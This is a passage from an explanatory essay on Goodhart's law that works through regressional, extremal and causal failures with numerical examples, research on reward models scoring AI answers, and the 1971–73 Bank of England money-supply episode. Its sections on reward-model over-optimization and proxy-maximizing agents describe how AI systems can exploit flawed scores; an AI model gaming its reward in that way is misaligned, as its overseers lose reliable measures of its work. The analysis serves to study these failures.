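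The falling correlation only partly answers the objection. The correlation falls because the top scores are so close together that noise swamps the differences between them. The underlying relation is unchanged, and one more point of score still goes with half a point more value, at the top as in the middle. A university might admit the top 1% of applicants by an entrance test and later find that the test hardly predicts its students' grades. Strathern's sentence fits this case, because the test is now a poor measure of the students it admitted, but Goodhart's doesn't, because the underlying relation still holds. The university would be wrong to scrap the test on this evidence, since it may still be effective at keeping weaker applicants out.

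Whether to call this Goodhart's law is therefore mostly a choice of words. Keeping it in the classification is useful, though, because it is the gap to expect when nobody has cheated and nothing has changed. Anyone who suspects gaming, as Flyvbjerg did, has to subtract that gap first.

### Shrinking the score and measuring again

If the city knows that half of the variance in its scores is noise, it can halve every score and stop being disappointed. Smith and Winkler recommend a general version of this, which they call "disciplined skepticism". Analysts state beforehand how they think the true values are distributed, combine that with each estimate by Bayes' rule, and choose by the result. High estimates shrink toward the average, and noisier ones shrink more.

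When all the estimates are equally noisy, shrinking them corrects the budget but leaves the ranking unchanged, so it doesn't affect which projects are chosen. Eliasson makes the same complaint about the British transport department's practice of raising cost estimates by the average overrun of comparable past projects. This can remove the average error without leading anyone to build better projects.

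When some estimates are noisier than others, shrinking them can change the choice. A commenter on *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* posted a puzzle that shows this. Ten boxes hold gold coins, and each has a label estimating how many. The first label reads 50 and is exact. Each of the other nine gives the true number plus the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and these labels read 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. The nine noisy labels have a variance of about 71, and the dice alone would produce about 66, which leaves almost nothing for real differences between the boxes. The highest label, 60, should therefore shrink nearly all the way to the nine labels' average of 48.6, to about 49.4, which makes the box with the exact 50 the better choice. Each of the other nine boxes held 45 coins.

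This worked because the labels came with a known amount of noise and there were enough of them to estimate the rest. A city comparing three bids for a tram line has neither advantage. Another commenter complained that it was not obvious which prior to use in such cases, and a wrong prior can hide an old mistake as easily as correct it.

The other remedy is to measure again. Garrabrant suggests choosing by one proxy and estimating the winner's value with a second whose errors are independent of the first's. If a new panel scores the winner of the ten thousand bids, its score will average 2.72, the bid's true worth, because the new panel's errors played no part in the choice. The city could instead have both panels score every bid and choose by the average. The winner would then be worth about 3.14 instead of 2.72, but its average score would be about 4.72, so the city would again overestimate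 it. The same second measurement can't fully serve both to improve the choice and to estimate the winner's value. Berman and colleagues found that cross-fitting, which picks the winner on one part of the data and values it on another before swapping the parts, gave the least biased estimates when the options were nearly equal.

Norway has tried something like this with infrastructure by having outsiders check the initial cost estimates, and Eliasson cites research showing that overruns fell radically afterward. The checks may also have discouraged promoters from biasing their estimates, so averaging out noise may not explain all of the improvement. A second opinion also isn't necessarily independent. Two consultants who rely on the same traffic forecast will share its errors, so the second will confirm the first one's overestimate. AI might make a second measurement cheaper, but two assessments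 from the same model could easily share errors too.

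## Extremal: when pushing harder stops helping

The city that chose its bus company by a noisy score got better buses as it considered more bids, even though the winner fell further short of its score each time. In the extremal form, pushing harder eventually stops improving the goal and may start to damage it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, compares the regressional form to interpolation and the extremal form to extrapolation. A city choosing among ordinary bids relies on a relation between score and service that it has already observed. If it chooses a bid unlike any it has seen, it is guessing that the relation still holds. The extremal form is harder to anticipate because the change tends to be sharp.

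### Two ways for the relation to fail

Suppose a foundation wants children to learn and gives its grants to the schools that set the most homework. It has studied thirty local schools, which set between one and five hours a week, and found that learning rises by about seven points for each extra hour. In fact, learning equals 10h − h²/2 for h hours of homework, so it peaks at ten hours. Between one and five hours, this curve stays within two points of a straight line, so the foundation doesn't notice the bend. It then searches the whole country and finds a school that sets twenty hours. Extending the straight line gives a predicted learning score of about 142, but the actual score is zero.

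Manheim and Garrabrant call this model insufficiency. The same relation holds everywhere, but the regulator's simplified version fits only the cases it was based on. They compare it to a machine-learning model that assumes a simple polynomial because the higher-order terms are small in its data. Selecting by the model's predictions leads toward cases where those terms are large.

Manheim and Garrabrant's second subtype is a change of regime. Suppose the straight line is exactly right for every day school, but the schools reporting twenty hours are boarding schools that count supervised evenings as homework. Their high number comes from a different process, as Robert Wadlow's height did. Manheim and Garrabrant take their examples from the weather. Wind gauges may read too low in winds beyond their design limits, so a reading at the limit goes with more damage than we would expect from the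 usual relation between wind speed and damage. Wind speed also changes with height differently near the ground than above the atmospheric boundary layer.

The distinction affects what the foundation could have known. It might have found the slight bend in the curve by measuring the thirty schools more carefully. But if the problem is boarding schools, the foundation could not have discovered this from data on day schools, however much it collected.

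Nobody cheated in either case, and the schools needn't know that the foundation exists. A spreadsheet that sorted schools by homework hours would send the money to the same place, so the extremal form passes the blind-rule test, just as the regressional form does. Manheim takes a similar view in *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, calling both forms mistakes of over-optimization. The extremal form does need a wide enough pool to select from. The homework rule worked as long as the foundation chose among its thirty local schools.

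### A circle of radius five

A mathematical example from Garrabrant shows how long the problem can stay hidden. The proxy and the goal each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and they are correlated, here at 0.8. Points more than a fixed distance from the center, here 5, are impossible. This limit removes only about one point in 5,000 and barely affects the correlation.

At a typical point, the goal is 0.8 times the proxy. The line through these points meets the circle of radius 5 where the proxy is about 3.9 and the goal about 3.1. Beyond that, the highest possible goal is √(25 − proxy²), which falls to 0 at a proxy of 5.

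| Proxy | Highest possible goal | Average goal | Points scoring at least this high | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 1.6 | 1 in 44 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 1 in 800 | 9.6 |
| 3.65 | 3.4 | 2.7 | 1 in 14,000 | 14 |
| 3.9 | 3.1 | 2.6 | 1 in 78,000 | 16 |
| 4.5 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1 in 130 million | 27 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | none | – |

The average goal starts to fall slightly before the line meets the circle, because the limit removes the best points first. A regulator picking points at random would need well over 20,000 draws to expect a proxy of 3.9. If it tested the proxy on 1,000 points, it would see the goal rise almost exactly as the 0.8 line predicts. The fall is also gentle at first, and the average goal is still higher at 27 bits than at 5.

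### What the theorems assume about the optimizer

Most formal results on the extremal form model optimization as selecting the options whose proxy score is above a threshold, and describe how the goal behaves among those options as the threshold rises. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this approach "mechanism agnostic". The theorems therefore hold whether a committee, a market or a turnstile does the selecting, and the proofs don't require anybody to want a high score. But the theorems can't show whether an optimizer that plans ahead would do more damage than a gate with the same threshold.

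El-Mhamdi and Hoang plot their results against the strength of selection in bits. Usefully, this scale ignores the units of the score, so a ministry doesn't optimize any harder by squaring every school's exam result. But bits measure selection relative to a pool of options. Choosing the best of a thousand carefully drafted plans counts as about 10 bits, and so does choosing the best of a thousand random ones, although the chosen plans may be nothing alike.

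### How fast large errors become rare

Whether harder selection keeps helping depends largely on how quickly very large errors become rare (the tail of the error distribution). Suppose half of the bus bids are good and worth 1, the other half are worthless and worth 0, and the score is again the value plus noise. A bid that scores 10 is either a good one with noise of 9 or a worthless one with noise of 10.

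If the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, noise of 9 is about 13,000 times as likely as noise of 10, so the bid is almost certainly good. Under a Laplace distribution, the density falls by the same factor (here 2.7) each time the noise rises by 1, so the odds in favor of a good bid are the same at every high score. Under a power law with density proportional to 1/x^3.5, where x is the noise, noise of 9 is only 1.4 times as likely as noise of 10. The table shows the chance that a bid with a given score is good, assuming that noise under the power law is at least 1.

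| Score | Bell curve | Laplace | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 81% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 69% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 59% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

Under the power law, a high score is a good sign at first, because any bid scoring below 2 must be worthless. But at a score of 100, the panel would do about as well choosing a bid at random.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for a goal that has an upper limit and errors that are independent of it. The paper studies a common practice in AI, in which a system drafts several answers and a scoring model picks one. As the score threshold rises, the goal reaches its maximum if the errors follow a bell curve, levels off if they follow a Laplace distribution, and returns to the average of all the options if they are heavy-tailed.

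El-Mhamdi and Hoang had earlier proved a similar result for a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1. With a power-law discrepancy, the average goal rises as selection gets stricter, then falls sharply, and ends where it would have been without any selection. In between, the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the options kept. With the bids, for example, a worthless one needs noise of at least 10 to clear a threshold of 10, and a good one needs at least 9. Under this power law, noise above a given level averages five thirds of that level, so the worthless bids that get through average a score of 16.7 and the good ones only 16.0. Ranking the admitted bids by score would therefore tend to put the worthless ones first. El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculate that the correlation between proxy and goal can fall as low as −1/2, even if the discrepancy is tiny across the whole pool.

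They give a rule of thumb for such thick-tailed discrepancies. If the correlation over the whole pool is ρ, keeping less than a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the options may be harmful. For a correlation of 0.9, the limit is about half of the options, or one bit. For 0.99, it is 14%, or 2.8 bits. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. Few institutions have a measure that good, but the rule applies only to thick tails. With bell-curve noise and the same correlation of 0.99, their other rule, which estimates when the proxy stops being useful for ranking the leading options, would put the limit at about 35 bits. A correlation computed over the whole pool is therefore a poor guide to how far anyone can push a proxy.

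If the goal has a heavy tail too, harm may come later or never. When the goal's tail is heavier than the discrepancy's, the correlation among the top options approaches 1, so the proxy gets better the harder the regulator selects. Scientific papers might be like this, if a few are worth thousands of ordinary ones and the measure's errors are modest. When the discrepancy's tail is much heavier, the proxy eventually becomes harmful, but in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's numerical example this happened only at about 22 bits, or one option in four million. The rule of thumb predicts 8 bits. The caption of their plot for this case describes the goal as rising steadily, which doesn't match the text, so the exact number may be unreliable.

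Log-normal errors are an intermediate case. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had no proof for it, but their computations suggested that the goal rises, falls, and then rises again to a new high. They warn that the numerics may be unreliable. Gui and colleagues' theorem covers this case and implies that the goal must eventually return to its average, so any second rise is temporary.

### A recommender that misjudges its user

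El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a simple recommender system. It shows a user a series of items, each represented by a number, and after each one the user says whether the next number should be higher or lower. The user's taste starts at 0.2 but drifts toward whatever they have already seen. The choice is among 100,000 versions of the algorithm, which differ only in how far they move the number after each answer.

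The proxy is each version's estimated satisfaction score over 100 rounds. Its one mistake is that it underestimates the drift in the user's taste. After 100 items, it still gives the original taste a third of the weight, when the true figure is only about 5%. Across all the versions, the proxy and the goal correlated at 0.8, which many institutions would be happy with. The version with the best proxy score, 61,099, had a true score of 986, while the best true score available was 56,539.

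This is a case of model insufficiency. Picking the highest of 100,000 scores takes no foresight. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't offer the example as compelling evidence about real systems, and their formula for satisfaction probably exaggerates the effect. It awards up to 100,000 points for one perfectly matched item but only about 100 for an item that misses by 0.1, so a version's total can depend on a few near-perfect matches, which comes close to building in the heavy tail. Still, the example shows that a plausible error in a model of people can be harmless for most options but ruinous for the one that scores highest.

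### Errors that depend on the goal

The errors considered so far are independent of the goal, but in practice errors often depend on it. A panel may find weak bids harder to judge than strong ones, for instance because weak bids leave out figures it needs. Gui and colleagues prove that if the errors follow bell curves whose spread depends on the true value, very strong selection picks options at whichever true value has the widest spread. If that value is low, the selected option is worse than one picked at random, even though no error has a heavy tail. In one of their simulated failures, the scorer still ranked options with an accuracy of 0.83.

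Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) give a similar example in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. The true values follow a bell curve. The scorer makes no mistakes about options more than one standard deviation from the average, but makes large, unbiased errors about the ordinary ones. Very high scores then go almost entirely to ordinary options that the scorer overrated, so excellent options are rarely selected. Kwa and colleagues state that the average true value of the selected options tends to 0. By the bell-curve formula it should tend to 1, the top of the ordinary range, but in both cases the average stops improving as selection gets stricter.

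Majka and El-Mhamdi study two kinds of dependence between the goal and the discrepancy. When both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the discrepancy, dependence changes only how fast the goal rises with the proxy. In the second case, the goal is never negative and averages 1, and large discrepancies occur mainly where the goal is small. Maximizing the proxy then drives the goal to zero, its minimum.

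They also find that the goal falls faster as the threshold rises when the discrepancy has a lighter tail, the opposite of what the independent case would suggest. This is partly because strength is measured by the threshold, and a given threshold admits fewer options when the tail is lighter. If strength is measured in bits instead, the shape of the tail no longer matters. Once selection is strong, the average goal among the top fraction α is approximately α, so each additional bit halves it. At 10 bits, about a thousandth of the original value is left.

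El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed an even worse case. The discrepancy between the measure and the goal has a mean of zero and the same variance at every value of the goal, but its tail is thicker where the goal is worse. As selection tightens, the expected value of the goal falls without limit. A regulator that checked only the average size of its errors would not detect the problem.

Majka and El-Mhamdi sort all these results by where the goal ends up. An outcome is benign if the goal still reaches its maximum even though the proxy stops being informative, weak if the goal stalls short of its maximum, and strong if the goal falls to its minimum. The 2024 paper used "weak" for over-optimization that is useless but not harmful and "strong" for any that is harmful, so the same case can have different labels under the two schemes.

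| Goal | Discrepancy | Goal under ever stricter selection | El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | Bell curve, smaller | Keeps rising | Very weak | Benign |
| Bounded | Exponential | Reaches a plateau | Weak | Weak |
| Bounded | Power law | Rises, then returns to its average | Strong | Weak |
| Exponential | Heavy-tailed, largest where the goal is small | Falls to its minimum | Not covered | Strong |

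The third row is the most likely to confuse readers. Under the newer definitions, it counts as only a weak failure when a city selects so hard that it does no better than choosing at random.

### What researchers have measured

Almost all the direct evidence about which kind of tail real proxies have comes from reward models. These are programs that score an AI system's answers roughly as human raters would, and developers train systems to raise these scores. Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models on tens of thousands of random or machine-written texts. The scores mostly looked like a bell curve, though one set of results was ambiguous. Searching deliberately for texts with very high scores produced only small gains.

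Light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues also had to explain why earlier experiments had found that optimizing too hard against a reward model makes answers worse. They think the errors in those experiments probably depended on the quality of the answers, which their theorem about light tails doesn't allow for.

Gui and colleagues measured this more directly, using questions whose answers can be checked. They tested 65 combinations of a task and a learned reward model, with 32 answers to each question from each of four language models. Choosing the top-scored answer from more candidates rarely gave worse results, and did so only in code generation. Choosing among 32 answers applies only 5 bits of selection, so these tests couldn't have revealed a tail problem that begins at 10 bits.

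In another experiment, they generated 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems and had four reward models score them. When the models were given both the question and the answer, none showed a statistically significant decline in the share of correct picks as the number of answers to choose from grew. When one model was given only the answers, that share peaked with 4 answers to choose from and was 6 percentage points lower with 256. When the researchers kept the question's place in the input but masked its content, the decline was no longer statistically significant. It therefore seems to have come from the unfamiliar input format rather than the missing information, which would make it a small change of regime.

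### Limited resources

Even a proxy that measures one thing perfectly can cause harm if raising it uses up resources that other valuable things need. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell modeled this in 2020, and Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization*, forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, restates and criticizes their results.

In the model, the state of the world consists of several features, all good to have. The true goal depends on all of them, but the proxy depends on only some. A budget limits how much of the features the world can have at once, and each feature has a minimum level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if a process settles at a state that maximizes the proxy, every feature the proxy leaves out is at its minimum. Otherwise, reducing one of those features would free up resources for a feature the proxy counts.

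Neth's example has two features, x and y, with floors at 0, and the goal is their sum. The budget is

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20.

Suppose x is the number of papers a university department publishes, y is their quality, and the university measures only x. The budget makes each additional paper more expensive than the last.

| Papers (x) | Most quality the budget allows (y) | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
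| 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 4.17 | 1.00 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The best possible total is 6.64, with papers and quality in balance. A department that starts at (3, 3) has a total of 6 and some spare resources. It can raise the total to 6.58 by using those resources to publish more. After that, each further paper lowers quality by more than it adds to x. The last 0.08-point increase in x lowers quality by a whole point, and at the maximum of x the total is 4.25, well below the start.

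The total for a department that starts at (2, 2) can also rise, from 4 to 6, before it drops to 4.25. This department ends slightly better off than it began, whereas the first department ends worse off when the same measure is pushed to the same limit.

Neth uses this to criticize compactness, the condition behind Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's stronger claim that over-optimization eventually does arbitrarily large harm. Compactness requires, roughly, that for any level of the true goal, the feasible states at or above that level (ignoring the floors) form a region with limits in every direction. It holds for both departments, yet the second one gains. The theorem guarantees harm only if the floors are low enough, and here the floor stops quality from falling any further. If the university required a quality of at least 2, the total could not end up below 6.

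The compactness condition is also too strict, because it rules out any goal whose value has a lower limit. If there is a limit to how bad a department can get, the condition fails, even though neglecting quality would still do damage.

Neth prefers two other conditions. Under Minimal Balance, every state that achieves the best possible total has at least one unmeasured feature above its floor, so maximizing the proxy can't produce the best state. Both departments meet this condition, because the best total requires some quality. Under Actual Balance, some unmeasured feature is above its floor now, and every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than the present one. Maximizing the proxy then eventually makes things worse than doing nothing would. This is true of the department at (3, 3) but not of the one at (2, 2).

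The two conditions correspond to two kinds of loss. Maximizing x gives a result 2.40 worse than the best possible state, so the university should measure and maximize the true total instead if it can do so for less than that. Compared with the starting point, maximizing x loses 1.75 for the first department and gains 0.25 for the second.

Actual Balance seems plausible for an institution that already does many things reasonably well, but less so for one failing at nearly everything, where pursuing a single crude target might well be an improvement. Neth also points out that all these theorems concern the long run, so they don't show how soon the decline begins.

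The model restricts where the process ends but not how it gets there. A funder that kept copying whichever department had the most papers, with small random changes each time, could reach the same place as a dean who planned it. So this route doesn't need a goal-directed optimizer either, although the dean would probably get there sooner.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a related result for agents that do have a goal. A sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true goal. But if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, maximizing some proxy with little of this information will improve on the present state of affairs. The paper calls this Goldilocks' law.

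### What optimization strength implies

Optimization strength determines how far along the curve a process gets, but the shape of the curve depends on the errors and the budget. Picking the best of eight billion options takes 33 bits of optimization, which could be safe if the errors follow a bell curve and the goal has no upper limit. With a thick-tailed proxy, a single bit can be too much, even if the proxy's correlation with the goal is 0.9. So we can't tell whether an institution serves its goal better or worse just from knowing that it optimizes harder than before.

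Theorems about the limit can also make the danger seem greater than it is at the selection strengths institutions use. Gui and colleagues simulated errors from a family of heavy-tailed distributions, all of which must eventually bring the goal back to its average as selection gets stronger. By the time selection reached the best of 512 candidates, the goal had clearly begun to fall with the heaviest tails but was still rising with the lightest.

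*Take Goodhart Seriously* is more pessimistic. It argues that the discrepancy can grow along any dimension the proxy leaves out, and that nobody can know its tail without being able to write down the true goal. Avoiding the worst outcome would require the discrepancy to have the lighter tail, which the paper considers unlikely for general-purpose AI. This argument supports caution better than it supports a prediction, because an unknown tail might also be light, as it seems to have been in the reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested.

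Stronger selection does reliably make past experience less relevant. Gui and colleagues prove a limit on how much a flaw at the top of the scores can affect the result. If the proxy is misleading only for the top 0.1% of options, the flaw can change the expected value of choosing the top-scoring of 10 options by at most 1% of the goal's full range. The limit is about 10% for 100 options and 63% for 1,000. A regulator that always chose among ten options could get good results from such a proxy for years without noticing the flaw.

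The city might have records of how 1,000 past bids turned out, all consistent with its scoring. If it then picks the highest-scoring of a million bids, the winner's score will typically be in the top millionth. The records most likely contain no bid from that range, so the city can't tell from them whether the winner is past the point where higher scores stop helping.

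## Causal: acting on the measure breaks the link

In the causal form, the regulator changes something in the world, and the change stops the proxy from tracking the goal. The city, by contrast, chose among its bus bids without changing them. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of someone who uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills, and builds so many in one area that they alter the wind there. The model was accurate before the windmills were built, but it no longer predicts the wind in that area.

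### Stairwell lights and repair calls

Suppose a city council owns forty apartment blocks and wants the apartments to be dry. Inspectors can't easily enter people's homes, so the council relies on two proxies, the share of stairwell lights that work and the number of tenants who call for repairs. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three places where a regulator might intervene.

Working lights and dry apartments can be correlated because they share a cause. Caretakers replace dead bulbs and also clear gutters, which keeps apartments dry, but the lights have no effect on the damp. Suppose lights and dryness have a correlation of 0.8 across the blocks, all of it due to caretaker hours. The council now gives every block the same generous number of hours. Lights and apartments both improve, so the tenants are better off. But the remaining differences between blocks come from unrelated things,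 such as a bad batch of bulbs or an old roof, so the correlation falls to zero. If the council keeps sending roofers to the darkest blocks, it will do no better than if it chose blocks at random.

Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher whose students take two tests with correlated scores. If she trains them in test-taking generally, both scores may rise, but the correlation between them will probably fall. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that the outcome need not be worse than if nobody had intervened, although trying to raise the metric further can be counterproductive.

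Tenants' calls are an intermediary between damp and the recorded count, since damp makes tenants call and their calls raise the count. The council replaces its phone line with a long online form. Fewer tenants report anything, so the count falls while the ceilings stay as damp as before. If the form deters only some tenants, the count partly measures who has the patience to fill it in, and if it stopped everybody from reporting, the count would carry no information about damp.

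A regulator can also break the link by acting on the metric itself. Suppose a council treats working stairwell lights as evidence of a busy caretaker, and so of dry apartments, and then sends an electrician to replace every dead bulb. The stairwells are safer, but the lights are no longer evidence of either. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a teacher who changes her students' grades. They count this as causal only if the teacher is the regulator. If a school board set the metric and she altered the grades without its knowledge, the case would be adversarial.

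None of these cases requires a mistake. A council that knew everything about bulbs and roofs would still lose its proxy if it replaced all the bulbs, though it would know this.

### Why choosing alone cannot do it

Suppose the council turns the number of calls into a score that is high when calls are few. The score equals dryness plus noise, both with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, like the scores of the bus bids. Blocks that happen to score 2 then have an average dryness of 1. If the online form instead brings every block's score to 2, the average dryness is still 0. In the notation of causal statistics,

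E[G | M = 2] = 1, but E[G | do(M = 2)] = 0,

where "do" marks a value that somebody has set rather than found.

A regulator that only selects stays on the left-hand side, even if it is wrong about the causes. Suppose an investor wants to buy dry apartment blocks and believes that electric light prevents damp. If she buys well-lit blocks, she will do just as well as an investor who knows about the caretakers. Her false belief does harm only once she starts replacing bulbs to prevent damp. Manheim and Garrabrant describe similar mistakes, such as overlooking a shared cause or an intermediate step. Under selection, these can produce regressional effects (more noise than the regulator expected) or extremal ones, but not causal ones. For example, if every block on the market has the same caretaker, the lights stop being a useful guide because the investor is choosing from an unusual group, though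 nobody has changed any of the blocks.

The distinction is harder to apply when the options are plans. A council that ranks ten proposals by how many repair calls each would leave is selecting from a list, but it then carries out the winning proposal, which may well be to scrap the phone line. Carrying out that proposal is an intervention, and it breaks the link just as if the council had thought of the online form itself. Selection rules out the causal form only if the options already exist and the regulator leaves them as they were.

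### A lever without a purpose

The blind-rule test removes the council's aims but still lets something adjust a lever. Suppose a program opens or closes one repair phone line at random each month, keeps the change if recorded calls fell, and reverses it if they rose. It makes no predictions and has no information about damp. After a few years it will probably have closed most of the lines, and the count will be low in dry and damp blocks alike. A budget formula that closed a third of the lines in every district would do similar damage without using the count. The causal form therefore needs an intervention, but whatever intervenes need not understand the goal or have one of its own. The tenants don't need to care about the score either, because they simply can't get through.

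One objection is that somebody chose the lever. An official connected the program to the phone lines, and if she had connected it to the roofers' schedule, the same trial and error might have led to dry apartments. The objection is stronger here than it was against the spreadsheet that ranked clinics. A ranking can work with any list, but a program can adjust only what somebody has connected to it, and that choice largely determines whether the goal benefits.

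The objection shows that a person's judgment is involved at some point, but not that the person must have been aiming at the metric. The official may have connected the program to the phones to save on staff, and the link between calls and damp would have broken in the same way.

But if the aim doesn't matter, a storm that broke the link by bringing down the phone lines would count too, and nobody would call that Goodhart's law. Manheim and Garrabrant's definition excludes the storm because it requires optimization to cause the collapse. It is less clear whether a reform counts if it is made for other reasons, in a system that the authorities are also steering by its numbers. Much of the British episode behind Goodhart's remark consisted of such reforms.

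### Competition and Credit Control

In *Competition and Credit Control*, Goodhart (2014) reconstructed the episode from his memories and the files of the Bank of England, where he had worked as an economist. By the end of 1970, the authorities had capped bank lending for six years. The large high-street banks, known as clearing banks, also ran an officially supported cartel that fixed the interest rates they charged borrowers and paid depositors. The two rates moved together, so the spread between them was constant throughout the period for which the Bank's economists had data.

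On May 14, 1971, the Bank published its plan *Competition and Credit Control*, which abolished the ceilings and the cartel. From then on, the authorities would influence credit through interest rates, sales of government debt and calls for *special deposits* (funds that banks had to place with the Bank). They wanted to control spending and inflation, and their guides included two measures of the money supply, M1 (roughly cash and current accounts) and M3 (which also includes deposits that earn interest).

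The Bank's economists had fitted equations that predicted each measure from incomes, prices and interest rates. In 1972 one of them concluded that such equations were accurate enough to be "a useful guide for monetary policy". Hacche quotes this conclusion in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, the Bank's 1974 study of what went wrong.

Some of the Bank's staff had seen part of the danger. In 1969 Goodhart and two colleagues each wrote a paper on alternatives to the ceilings. The common theme was that if the ceilings and the cartel both went, the authorities should keep some power to limit how much banks could bid for deposits. In February 1971 Goodhart also advised concentrating on M1, because customers moving money around after the reform would make M3 misleading. The Bank then sent the Treasury a paper that toned down the advice about M1 and left out the limits on bidding. Its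 main argument, based on statistics, was that imposing ceilings had had no measurable effect on M3, so removing them should have none either. Goodhart comments that this might have been true if the cartel had stayed.

Once the cartel was gone, the clearing banks competed for market share by paying more for deposits while keeping lending rates low. Most British companies had both deposits and an overdraft they could draw on at will, so they could pay a bill from either. When the spread between deposit and lending rates is wide, using the deposit is cheaper. As the spread narrows, borrowing and leaving the deposit in place costs less. A company that borrows instead raises both bank lending and M3 without spending more than it otherwise would.

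At times in 1972 and 1973 the spread became negative. Suppose a company could borrow at 11% and earn 12% on a deposit at another bank. By borrowing £10 million and depositing it, the company would make £100,000 a year and add £10 million to M3 without buying anything. Bankers called this the merry-go-round, or round-tripping.

In the first half of the 1973/74 financial year, M3 rose by £3.7 billion, an annual rate of almost 30%. This was about £1 billion above the forecast, and an official analysis attributed perhaps a third of the error to the merry-go-round. Hacche tested the older equations over the ten quarters from late 1971 to early 1974. The M3 equation significantly underpredicted growth in eight of them, while the M1 equation was significantly wrong in only two. Over roughly the same period, M1 grew by about 20%, M3 by about 75% and companies' holdings of M3 by about 100%.

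The Bank's calls for special deposits made things worse. They were meant to reduce lending by leaving banks short of funds. Under the cartel, a bank short of funds had no reason to bid for more, but now the banks did bid. This pushed deposit rates up faster than lending rates, and the narrower spread encouraged more borrowing to redeposit. If a formula had called for special deposits whenever M3 grew too fast, each call would have narrowed the spread and made M3 grow faster still, triggering another call. This loop would have kept going without any official intending it.

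### The corset

Goodhart was on leave for much of this period. Soon after returning in the autumn of 1973, he identified the pattern of interest rates as the main cause. He thought, and still thinks, that much of the growth in M3 was artificial, although there was also a real boom that monetary policy did nothing to restrain. Inflation later passed 25%, and he leaves open how much of it was due to money rather than to the oil shock and wages linked to prices.

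In November 1973 the prime minister, Edward Heath, wanted slower monetary growth without higher interest rates. Goodhart compared four controls and recommended the one he thought least harmful. If a bank's interest-bearing deposits grew faster than a set path, it would have to deposit about 25% of the excess at the Bank of England without interest. A bank that paid 12% on an extra £100 could lend only £75, so the money it lent would cost 16%. Bidding for deposits to fund cheap loans would no longer be profitable. A colleague named the scheme the "corset" because it used an external constraint to conceal internal flab.

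Goodhart told the Bank's governors that the policy's main object appeared to be "presentational", to reduce the observed growth of the money supply. It was doubtful that anyone wanted to restrict the economy, and borrowers whom the banks turned away would mostly find credit elsewhere. The regulator was knowingly intervening on the metric itself. Removing deposits created by the merry-go-round, which had nothing to do with spending, should arguably have brought M3 closer to what it was meant to measure. But if ordinary lending also moved outside the banks, the lower figure would understate how much credit there was.

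The corset began in December 1973 and was in force most of the time until 1980. In the quarter after it began, M3 grew less than Hacche's equation predicted, for the only time in the ten quarters. He thinks this was partly because companies were unwinding their round trips. Broad money still had a key role in British policy from 1976 to 1987, according to Hotson's *British Monetary Targets, 1976 to 1987* (2020).

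### The Lucas critique

The American economist Robert Lucas made a related argument about economic models at around the same time. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (Lucas, 1976), he describes the standard practice of writing the economy as

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t)),

where y is the state of the economy, x the policy, ε random shocks and θ a set of numbers estimated from past data. To compare policies, economists kept θ fixed and put in different values of x.

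Lucas objected that θ summarizes people's decisions, which depend partly on what they expect the government to do. If λ describes the policy rule, θ must be written as θ(λ), because it changes when the rule does. A model that treats θ as fixed can therefore forecast the next quarter well and still be no use for comparing policies.

One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. The usual method assumed that firms expect every change in the credit to be permanent. But a firm that expects the credit to disappear next year has a reason to buy now. Lucas supposed that the credit was typically absent for five years and then available for one, with a cost of capital of 14% a year and equipment that lost 15% of its value each year. Introducing the credit would then raise the stock of equipment that firms wanted by about 4.5 times as much as the usual method predicted. He thought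 the true ratio was probably somewhat smaller, because firms can't adjust within a single year.

Lucas says his argument doesn't depend on anyone having estimated the old structure badly, because the true structure changes after the policy does. The critique matches the causal form in this respect, but it applies only if people look ahead. If firms bought equipment by a fixed rule, such as replacing every machine after seven years, θ would stay the same under any tax credit. The Lucas critique therefore applies only when the measured parties have goals, which isn't required for the damage done by the online form and the windmills.

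The remedy he proposed also depends on people who look ahead. If a government follows a stable rule that the public understands, people's responses become predictable, and economists can estimate how they differ between rules. This requires data from more than one rule, which the Bank lacked in 1971 because the British spread had never varied, so it could only look abroad. Canada had abolished a similar cartel in 1967, and one of Goodhart's colleagues studied the results before Britain's reform. Hacche later noted that Canada's money supply had grown more than past experience suggested, much as Britain's had.

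### What kind of failure it was

Garrabrant regards the adversarial form as the main mechanism behind the original law. Goodhart gives this some support in his encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law*, where he explains that when the authorities change how they control something, the people they control usually have an incentive to adjust their behavior to meet the target.

The events of 1971–73 don't fit this description well. The banks wanted market share and the companies wanted cheap funds. Nobody gained from a higher M3 figure as such, and no bank was trying to defeat the Bank of England. The blind-rule test supports this. If each company's treasurer were a program that paid every bill from the cheaper source, and each bank raised its deposit rate by formula when it ran short of funds, M3 would still have grown sharply. Hacche mentions that some customers may have acted more strategically,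 drawing on their overdrafts early because they feared that the ceilings would return, but he adds that nobody knows how much of the growth this explains.

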